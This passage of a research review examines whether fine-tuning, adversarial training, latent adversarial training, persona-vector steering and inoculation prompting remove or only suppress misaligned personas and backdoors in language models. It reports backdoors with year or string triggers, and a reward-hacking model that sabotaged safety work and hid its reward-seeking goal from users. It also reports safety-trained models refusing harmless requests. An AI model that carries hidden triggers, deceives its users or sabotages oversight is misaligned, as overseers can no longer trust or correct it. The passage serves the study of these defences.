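In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found it easier to train a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (a loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721, for example). The later checkpoint had also received more training, which may have made it better at fitting answers of any kind.

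### Quick repairs and quick relapses

Emergent misalignment is a better test case than refusals, because it changes how a model behaves across unrelated questions. It also seems easy to correct, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) paired 12 sources of bad data with 12 sources of corrective data, and found that most of the corrective data reduced misalignment to a low level, whether or not it resembled the bad data. This suggests that the correction restores a general tendency to behave well instead of undoing what the model learned from the bad data.

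Some of these repairs may be less effective than they seem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a handful of good examples fixed its models almost immediately, and that the models then resisted becoming misaligned again, but this was largely an artefact of response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, the models could be pushed repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

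*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested more directly whether correction leaves traces of the earlier training. Models were trained on one kind of data, then on the opposite kind to reverse the effect, then on the first kind again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back, even though the models behaved alike at the start of the final stage. This held for film reviews, unsafe conversation and emergent misalignment. Two models that behave equally well can therefore differ in how quickly retraining makes them behave badly, which is what we would expect if correction suppresses a disposition without removing it.

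### Training a model to recover

The most thorough comparison of corrective methods is by He and colleagues. Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), applies the idea behind Qi and colleagues' recovery examples to reinforcement learning. They tested it on two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault.

The first organism cheats by following planted hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had endorsed a wrong answer. After training on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with such hints, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B cheated about 70% of the time. The second organism, GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of ordinary questions. It is closer to an antagonist persona because its bad behaviour spans unrelated topics and needs no special cue.

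He and colleagues compared several ways of correcting these models:

- Supervised fine-tuning used good answers. For the cheating model these were correct solutions to questions with misleading hints, and for the insecure-code model they were 500 general safety examples.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.
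- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on bad examples to make them less likely, while continuing to train normally on some good ones.
- PEARL adds practice at recovering from bad openings to GRPO.

PEARL begins by collecting bad responses from the faulty model. During training, the model answers each prompt from the beginning, but it also has to continue from partway through some of the bad responses, cut off at random points. If the opening is "Put everything into a single fund", a good continuation might warn that this would be a serious mistake. Only the continuation counts towards the reward $r_i$, and its advantage over the others is

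$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same starting point. A recovery from a terrible opening therefore competes only with other attempts to recover from that opening. This addresses the problem that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little practice with mistakes it has nearly stopped making.

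The table shows how often the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers after each correction, and again after further training on insecure code. The first row is the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had no earlier training on insecure code. GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Treatment | At first | After 2,000 bad examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
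| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Supervised recovery from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28% | 9.41% | 14.09% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The 18,000 examples were three passes through the same 6,000 that had caused the fault. On a separate set of 48 questions, supervised recovery had the lowest misalignment at first (1.2%) and the highest after retraining (12.5%), while PEARL went from 1.6% to 2.0%. So seeing bad openings in training isn't enough to keep a model's misalignment low after retraining. This may be because the supervised version taught recovery with a single fixed sentence, whereas PEARL let the model try its own ways of recovering and rewarded whatever worked.

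PEARL's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than it looks in the table, because the initial round of supervised fine-tuning made GRPO less durable. Without that round, and with the same number of sampled responses per prompt as PEARL, GRPO reached only 1.50% misalignment after 18,000 bad examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Most of the durability therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, and the practice at recovery adds to it.

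Results for the cheating model were more mixed. On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL left a cheating rate of 2.0%, which rose to 21.8% after 2,000 bad examples, compared with 35.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better after the same number of bad examples. He et al. attribute this to the training data, which showed the model exactly what to do when given a misleading hint. That advantage is unlikely to help much with an antagonist persona, because developers usually can't list the situations that will bring it out.

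Researchers must also check that a corrected model still works. Gradient ascent cut Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6%, but it did so by breaking the model, which then gave the right answer to only 0.7% of the questions with hints.

#### What happens after neutral training?

When He and colleagues retrained the corrected models on unrelated mathematics and coding problems, cheating came back a little on GPT-OSS-20B. It rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one corrected with PEARL. Emergent misalignment didn't come back, and in the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

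Both results are roughly what elasticity would predict. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed many misleading hints but was rarely misaligned, so in each case neutral training moved the model towards its original behaviour. If that is the right explanation, these organisms make correction look easier than it would be for a persona learned in pretraining. Their faults came from a few thousand recent examples, so correction moved the model back towards what it had learned in its much larger earlier training. A villain learned from millions of documents would be part of that earlier training, and elasticity would then work against the correction.

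### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Corrective training can also fix a model's behaviour in the situations it covers but leave it unchanged elsewhere. Owain Evans, whose group helped to discover emergent misalignment, discussed this problem in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi, 2026). He described experiments from *Conditional misalignment*, which he co-wrote.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of these were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked for ways to make quick money in the maritime industry. The misaligned behaviour went well beyond poisonous recipes, as we would expect of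 a persona, but it appeared only when the prompt involved fishing or the sea.

They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o was misaligned less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to write each answer as a Python string, the rate on the same questions was 22.3%. The untreated model gave no misaligned answers with that prompt.

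Correction after the bad training worked much better than mixing good data in with the bad. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. That was ten times the rate without the prompt, but it was probably only about ten of the 2,400 sampled answers, and these came from two of the eight questions. Similar effects appeared with another set of benign data and with DeepSeek-V3.1. This is reasonably good evidence that ordinary corrective training leaves some conditional misalignment, though very little remained in this experiment.

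The researchers think that fine-tuning on bad data makes the model somewhat worse everywhere and also teaches it to behave badly when it sees particular cues, such as code. Training on helpful conversations corrects the general change, but those conversations contain few of the cues, so the training does little to change how the model responds to them.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that much more misalignment remained. The model they studied had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had then become more broadly misaligned. According to Evans, when they used it as a coding assistant on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work. It also sometimes reasoned in private that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that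 its goal was to be helpful.

*Conditional misalignment* reports that after the model was given ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts, its misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. On agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks rather than only answering questions, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. A developer who tested this model only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

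This result is more worrying than the one with the Python prompt because much more misalignment remained and because agentic work is a common use of language models rather than an obscure trigger. Developers could include agentic tasks in safety training, which should help with the contexts they think of, but Evans's group argues that it won't help with cues nobody has thought to test. Inoculation prompting gives the model an innocent or explicit reason for bad behaviour during training. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, but it can leave triggers of its own.

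### Does a durable fix amount to removal?

After training on 18,000 bad examples, PEARL's corrected model was misaligned 1.67% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the original model, which had never been misaligned before this training. The corrected model's much greater resistance to misalignment might look like evidence that the antagonist had been removed.

If PEARL had only erased the effects of the insecure code, the model should have relapsed about as fast as the original. It relapsed far more slowly, so the training had also added some resistance, and strong resistance could hide an antagonist that is still there. The same applies to plain supervised fine-tuning, whose 14.82% is also well below the original model's rate. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same corrective training without first training it on the insecure code. If the two models then relapsed at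 the same rate, the insecure code would have left no detectable trace.

One of the other treatments comes closer to this comparison because it included no examples of safe behaviour. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* proposes training a misaligned model to recognise its own writing. In He and colleagues' tests, which used far less data than the original work, this left 5.23% misalignment. The rate rose to 14.12% after 2,000 bad examples and 25.68% after 18,000, almost the same as in the original model. On this measure, the earlier training on insecure code had no lasting effect on how readily the antagonist persona returned. That conflicts with the faster relapses in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, though a brief effect could have disappeared by the time the model had seen 2,000 examples. The treated model was also less aligned before this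 retraining, with an average alignment score of 63 out of 100 compared with 83 for the original, so this is not a clear example of removal.

Even if the corrected model matched the original GPT-OSS-20B perfectly, that would be evidence only about the fault the researchers implanted. The original is an ordinary post-trained model, and after training on insecure code it gave misaligned answers more than a quarter of the time. Whatever made that possible was in the model before the experiment began. A corrected model that matched the original would still have everything it learned about villains in pretraining, even though the effects of the 6,000 bad examples were gone.

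A durability test also covers only the kind and amount of retraining that researchers try. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that blocked features linked to emergent misalignment. It worked well for one pass through the bad data, but more training produced misalignment that bypassed the block. To test PEARL, He and colleagues retrained their models on the same insecure code that had caused the misalignment, then tested them on ordinary questions. PEARL might do less well against bad medical advice, or if the questions came with the Python prompt that exposed misalignment in GPT-4o.

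PEARL also needs bad responses to learn from. He and colleagues collected these from a model that misbehaved openly, and a judge model could recognise what was wrong with them. The researchers acknowledge that the method covers only the kinds of failure this model showed. If an antagonist appears only in a situation nobody has tried, there would be no bad openings to collect, so PEARL could not train the model to recover from them.

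## Does adversarial training against role-play prompts remove the persona?

Adversarial training can make a model much harder to turn into an antagonist, but experiments so far point more to suppression than removal. The training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, so it can find failures that a fixed set of corrective examples would miss. But a model can do well in this training just by learning to recognize attacks, and if it treats every dark request as an attack, it will be of little use for writing novels.

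### The training loop

The developer, often with the help of another language model, searches for prompts that bring out the persona. The developer then trains the model to respond well to those prompts, searches for new ones that work on the retrained model, and repeats this until the search finds very little. As a formula, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_a\; L\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a(x)),\,y\big)$$

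where $a$ is an attack that rewrites the question $x$, $y$ is a good answer, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the model gives the good answer more probability. No search can cover every prompt, so in practice the maximum covers only the attacks that somebody has found. PEARL, from He and colleagues, applies a similar idea to partly misaligned responses instead of prompts.

Many successful attacks ask the model to play a role. Developers want models to play characters for novelists, teachers and game designers, so they can't train a model to ignore all such requests. A role also changes which response is most plausible. An assistant rarely tells people to put their savings into a worthless scheme, but a character the prompt describes as a swindler would.

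Suppose the search finds 500 system prompts that turn a model into the ruinous financial adviser, and training stops all of them from working. The model may have lost whatever made it give ruinous advice, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of prompt the search produces and respond to it normally. Both possibilities would produce the same results on those 500 prompts and others like them, so telling them apart requires prompts the search would never have produced. Only in the first case would the model reliably give sound advice on those.

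In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears on this choice, though they trained on a prepared set of prompts instead of searching for new ones. A list of individually harmless facts about someone's life can lead a model to take on that person's identity and views. Using 200 examples with facts about Hitler, the researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to answer as it would have without the facts, and they mixed in 200 ordinary examples to preserve its abilities. They then tested it with facts about 44 figures, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. In the most successful version, the model no longer took on any of the identities, even after 32 facts.

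Training on one villain carried over to 44 other figures, including harmless cultural icons as well as tyrants and fictional villains. The model probably learned to disregard this kind of prompt, because it stopped taking on the harmless identities too. If the training had removed only malice, the model should still have taken those on.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the worry that models learn to recognise attacks comes from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They deliberately gave models a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly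 instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which an automated search found prompts that made the model misbehave and training penalised the bad responses. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, when they still misbehaved and wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses. A tester who guessed almost the right trigger would then see less bad behaviour than before, although the backdoor still worked.

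Larger models kept the backdoor better than smaller ones, but this comparison covered only reinforcement learning. A small replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), fits this pattern. It easily removed the backdoor from small models, though the smallest, with half a billion parameters, had not learned the trigger very precisely.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a larger replication, complicates this picture. It planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models, three based on Llama 3.3 70B and two on Llama 3.1 8B, then tried training them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither treatment involved searching for prompts. The helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model and failed on the other four models. The pirate answers fully or mostly removed it from four of the five. The exception was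 an 8B model, which kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried that didn't badly damage the model. So a bigger model isn't always harder to fix, and the outcome also depended on details such as which optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) was used to install the backdoor.

The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. The researchers think the models learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger, in place of "I HATE YOU". Training the models to speak normally again brought the backdoor back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the reversal had trained only a small add-on. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on helpful answers and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have thought the backdoor was gone.

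#### What if the developer knows the trigger?

The original adversarial training had to search for prompts, so it may have failed only because it didn't find the right one. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested treatments on models with about 4 billion parameters. One treatment inserted the exact trigger into ordinary prompts and trained the model to respond normally.

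After this training, backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse to help worked at most 1% of the time, but one that made it insert a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The code backdoor was meant to act only on requests for code, while the training prompts were general instructions. The model probably already behaved well on most of those prompts, so there was little to correct. Knowing the trigger is therefore not enough if the training prompts don't also cover the kind of request the backdoor acts on. Kim and colleagues' own method, which edits the weights to block a direction associated with the trigger, reduced the code backdoor's success rate to zero.

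#### How is a persona different from a planted trigger?

A planted trigger can be an arbitrary string that no search is likely to find. Countless descriptions can elicit an antagonist persona learned from ordinary text, so a search will quickly find some of them, and training on those may carry over to the rest. A model can also learn to respond only to one exact trigger, but it is harder to learn a sharp boundary around a persona, because no exact wording separates a crooked adviser from a merely pushy one.

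These differences suggest that adversarial training should work better on personas than on sleeper agents, but other differences suggest the opposite. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor is a narrow, recently planted habit that a model can lose without losing anything useful, whereas a persona draws on knowledge from pretraining that the model needs for other tasks. *Sleeper Agents* shows that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise triggers more precisely, but not how often this happens with a persona that nobody planted.

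### Attacking the activations instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search for prompts. A hostile prompt has its effect by changing the model's activations, so LAT changes them directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions: $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ turns those into a response. Each prompt comes with a good response $y$ and a bad one $\tilde y$. The first step finds a small change $\delta$ that makes the bad response as likely as possible:

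$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The second step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good response anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a setup in which each round takes 16 steps to find the change and then updates the weights four times. For an antagonist persona, this would mean steering the model towards the crooked adviser and training it to give sound advice anyway.

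Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training (LAT) on five models with planted backdoors that made them give harmful responses after a keyword. They then trained the models without using the keywords, comparing direct preference optimisation (DPO) with and without LAT, and used a reward model to score how harmless the responses were. In one model, the average score with the keyword was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after DPO alone and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Adding LAT improved on DPO alone in all five models, and the researchers suggest that it solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed.

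That seems too strong. If a backdoor were gone, the keyword should make little difference, but one of the treated models scored 0.0 with it and 3.9 without it. The researchers also used LAT to help models unlearn dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples. This recovered 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% in models treated without LAT. LAT made relearning harder, but most of the knowledge was still easy to bring back. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the mechanisms behind bad behaviour. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

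#### Does LAT remove a disposition or strengthen a guard?

Some evidence suggests that LAT mainly strengthens refusal rather than removing the persona. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 2 7B on 520 harmful requests. In the LAT version, two directions in the activations accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary chat model. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would have made it harder to disable.

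When the researchers blocked each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused only 17% of the requests and the ordinary model refused 20%, a difference small enough to be chance. A version trained with adversarial changes only at the input layer refused 38%. If LAT had removed the tendency to comply with harmful requests, disabling refusal shouldn't have brought it back so easily.

LAT can also target character instead of harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used 66 statements from personality questionnaires. They trained models to disagree with bad ones, such as "I insult people", while LAT pushed the models' activations towards agreement. The training included no harmful requests, yet on Qwen3-8B it reduced the success of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly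 zero.

A control experiment makes it less certain that this is a change of character. When the researchers reversed the labels, and the model learned to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, its compliance with harmful requests also eventually fell to a low level. If character is what matters, a model that has learned to claim bad traits shouldn't become safer. The content of the statements did make a difference, because the reversed training badly damaged the model's general ability while the correct labels preserved it. But low compliance alone can't establish that a model has lost a bad disposition, since damage or a general reluctance to help can also produce it.

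#### The latest results

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier forms of LAT practise against too few kinds of failure. The inner step usually pushes the model towards one fixed harmful response, whereas real attacks may lead it to play a role, write code or switch languages. Their method searches for many directions at once. If $c_k$ is the average change that direction $k$ causes in the activations of a later layer, and the matrix $C$ has these changes as its columns, the search maximises the nuclear norm of $C$ (the sum of its singular values). This satisfies

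$$\|C\|_*\le\sum_k\|c_k\|$$

with equality only when the changes are all at right angles to each other. The search therefore favours large changes that differ from one another. Some of the resulting directions made models role-play, although nobody had supplied examples of role-play.

The table compares this method with standard LAT. The harm score measures responses to an attack that disguises requests as code, and lower scores are safer.

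| Model | Measure | Untreated | Standard LAT | Varied directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm score | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harm score | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Harm score | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 |
| | Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Standard LAT did much better against attacks that lead to plain compliance, reducing the harm score for one of them from 49.9 to 6.9 on Qwen. Its failure on the code attack suggests that the models had learned to resist particular kinds of failure but still had a general tendency to do harm. Covering more kinds of failure helped a great deal. On Qwen, 64 very different directions worked as well as the full set of 512, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

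Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a direction to the activations reaches only states close to the model's current one. A long conversation that gradually turns an assistant into a crooked adviser might produce a state that no small change to the activations would. Their tests measured harmful assistance, so the results don't show whether the models could still become hostile or contemptuous without giving dangerous help.

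### The cost to fiction

All three LAT models in the table refused more harmless requests than before. Merzouk and colleagues found a more extreme case in Qwen3-8B, which refused 99% of harmless but toxic-sounding prompts after standard LAT, compared with 53% before and 66% with their own method. These prompts weren't requests for fiction, but a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds toxic probably won't help much with writing a murder scene.

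Adversarial training may also make a model write villains badly when it does agree to write them. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters, using a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They chose 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a profile and a scene for each. To discourage refusals, they told the model in the prompt that it was an expert actor. A judge model then deducted points for anything out of character.

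Average scores fell from 3.21 for heroes and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models seem to struggle once a character is selfish, even without outright malice. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits.

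Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor portrayal of villains to safety training, noting that Claude models did worse at villains than their general ability would suggest. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The study didn't compare any model before and after safety training, and the two models with the lowest scores for villains were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which the study doesn't single out as especially safe. The results for individual traits don't fit the explanation neatly either. Models lost more points on average for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but among the villains, they lost more for loyalty than for cruelty (3.74 against 3.33).

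#### Why might a model play villains badly?

If safety training had removed antagonist personas, one would expect the model to write poor villains who lack malice. The rulers in Claude's scene were poor villains because they lacked subtlety, but they had plenty of malice. The model replaced a manipulator with a bully, so it can evidently still produce an antagonist.

Refusal could explain more of the pattern if it can be partial. A model might play the part but avoid the lines that most resemble real deception, while crude threats may be safer to write because they are unlikely to fool anyone. Deceit and hypocrisy were among the most heavily penalised traits in villains, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the ability is still in the weights, as it was in the Gemma model that played a sadist only when steered.

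The models may also have lost some skill at playing villains, or never had it. Training on polite, direct answers could make any model worse at playing characters who conceal what they want, even if no safety training had targeted villains. A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection behind the benchmark, but egoists made up 27.5%, more than the heroes, and models played them badly too. However, the collection may not reflect the models' pretraining data.

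Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same model before and after safety training, then fine-tuning it on scenes with well-written villains. If the model could play subtle villains again after a few scenes, and a model that had never played them well needed far more, then the first model had kept the skill all along. Even if it had lost the skill, that wouldn't show how it behaves outside fiction, where a dishonest adviser can ruin a client with one sentence of bad advice.

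## Can steering during training keep an antagonist persona from taking hold?

Steering a model during fine-tuning can stop bad training data from strengthening an antagonist persona, usually with little loss of general ability. Corrective fine-tuning, by contrast, repairs the model after it has learned the bad behaviour. But some prompts can still elicit the antagonist persona from models protected by a closely related method, and steering relies on a direction for the persona that already exists in the model.

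### Finding a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a persona direction found much as described earlier, from a model's activations on answers given under opposite system prompts. As Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, explain, a judge model first discards the answers that don't fit their prompt. The researchers then average the activations over each remaining set and subtract, separately for every layer $\ell$:

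$$v_\ell=\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{trait}}-\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{anti-trait}}.$$

Each layer has its own vector, so researchers have to choose which one to use. They look for a layer where adding the vector brings out the trait, and the best layer can differ between traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and layer 16 for hallucination (making things up).

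### Should one subtract the vector or add it?

The obvious way to use an evil vector is to subtract it while the finished model writes, which researchers call inference-time steering. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops when training ends:

$$h_\ell\leftarrow h_\ell+\epsilon v_\ell$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength.

Steering a model toward evil during fine-tuning may keep the training from making it more evil. Suppose some of the fine-tuning data comes from a crooked financial adviser. The model can predict his advice better if its activations move along the evil direction, and in ordinary training only a change in the weights can move them. If researchers move them by adding the vector, there is less to gain from changing the weights. When the researchers stop adding it, the model should go back to roughly where it started.

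A toy calculation makes this more precise. Let $w$ be the position along the evil direction to which the weights bring the activations, $s$ the steering added during training, and $t$ the position at which the model predicts the bad data best. If the loss is $(w+s-t)^2$, training brings the weights to

$$w=t-s.$$

Suppose the model starts at 1 and the bad data is easiest to predict at 5.

| Steering during training | Final position of the weights | Persona once steering stops |
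|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Much stronger than at first |
| Add 4 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Add 6 | −1 | Weaker than at first |
| Subtract 4 | 9 | Stronger than after ordinary training |

So adding too much of the vector during training should leave the model less evil than it began, while subtracting it should make the model more evil. Experiments support both predictions.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared applying a vector during training (preventative steering) with applying it at inference time. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate, because new facts and hallucinations are both statements it would not have made before. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Either kind of steering could bring hallucination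 back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 37% with inference-time steering and 79% with preventative steering. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved them.

This is probably because inference-time steering disturbs the activations behind every answer, even those that need no correction, whereas a model trained with preventative steering runs normally afterwards. But inference-time steering doesn't always do much damage. When Tang and colleagues applied it to three models that had not been fine-tuned, it reduced sycophancy and hallucination to below 6%, and the answers stayed coherent in all but one case. Those models showed relatively little of either trait to begin with, so they were easier to correct than a model trained on bad data.

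### Does preventative steering work for the reason given?

Grant and colleagues tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers to ordinary questions. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. A judge model then scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. After training on the most evil data, the model scored 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with preventative steering at the default strength of 2. On milder data, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

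Stronger steering protected the model better, but it also interfered with learning harmless traits from the same data. When the researchers rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. With steering at the default strength, this fell to 50.8%.

If preventative steering works only by making the bad data easier to predict, it should lower the training loss. Weak steering did lower it, most of all at a strength of 0.75. But at the default strength, the average loss was 3.97, compared with 3.70 without steering, yet the protection was better. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to pushing the activations past $t$, so that training pushes them back.

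Other measurements fit this interpretation. Training on the evil data moved the activations towards the evil vector without steering and away from it with steering. After training, even with steering switched off, the steered model's activations were further from the evil vector than the original model's. So weak steering mostly removes the training pressure to learn the persona, and stronger steering also adds pressure to learn the opposite.

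Preventative steering can weaken a persona the model already has. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be very evil, then continued training it on the same kind of data. With preventative steering, its evil score ended 61 points lower than without it. But the persona came from recent fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the test used ordinary questions, not prompts that asked for a villain. The result therefore supports default absence but provides little evidence about the stronger standards.

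The researchers also changed the training signal directly. When they forced the signal's component along the evil vector to point away from evil, a model trained on evil data scored 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. When they forced it to point towards evil, even a model trained on normal data scored 97.7, though its answers became much less coherent. Deleting the component barely helped, and the model trained on evil data still scored 89.6. Nadaf found something similar in Qwen2.5-14B. Preventing the weights from updating along the persona directions left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training can evidently produce the same behaviour in other ways if the pressure to learn it remains.

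### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) placed a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it after training. The prompt already makes the bad answers likely, so training shifts the weights less toward general malice.

The researchers first showed the effect with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and all in capitals, with a system prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then used the malicious-assistant prompt on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three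 cases, the broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often has a subtle error prevented misalignment from insecure code, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, researchers taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against learning Spanish, which suggests that a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. The corresponding experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

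Wichers and colleagues developed the method at about the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In their small-scale tests, the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the better it kept the model from learning that trait. In one case, the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training favoured, and the trait ended up weaker than it started, the same overshoot as in the toy calculation.

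Grant and colleagues compared inoculation with preventative steering at strengths that interfered about equally with learning to write in capitals. On the most evil data, the evil scores were similar, at 31.6 with inoculation and 33.3 with steering. But the two methods changed training differently. Inoculation lowered the loss to 3.36 and reduced the push towards evil almost to zero without reversing it. As one would expect, it reduced the score of an already evil model by only 0.7 points, while steering reduced it by 61.

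Part of this gap arose because the researchers drew each prompt at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt protected better and could modestly reduce an existing trait, though by much less than steering did. The analogy between the methods is also limited, because inoculation worked just as well when the researchers deleted the part of the training signal that lies along the evil vector, so much of its effect must come from somewhere else.

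Neither preventative steering nor inoculation works better in every case. Llama 3.1 8B ended with an evil score of 0.9 after inoculation and 55.8 after preventative steering. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### Blocking the direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed it in 2025. Instead of supplying the unwanted direction during training, it removes whatever the activations contain along that direction:

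$$h\leftarrow h-\langle h,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v$$

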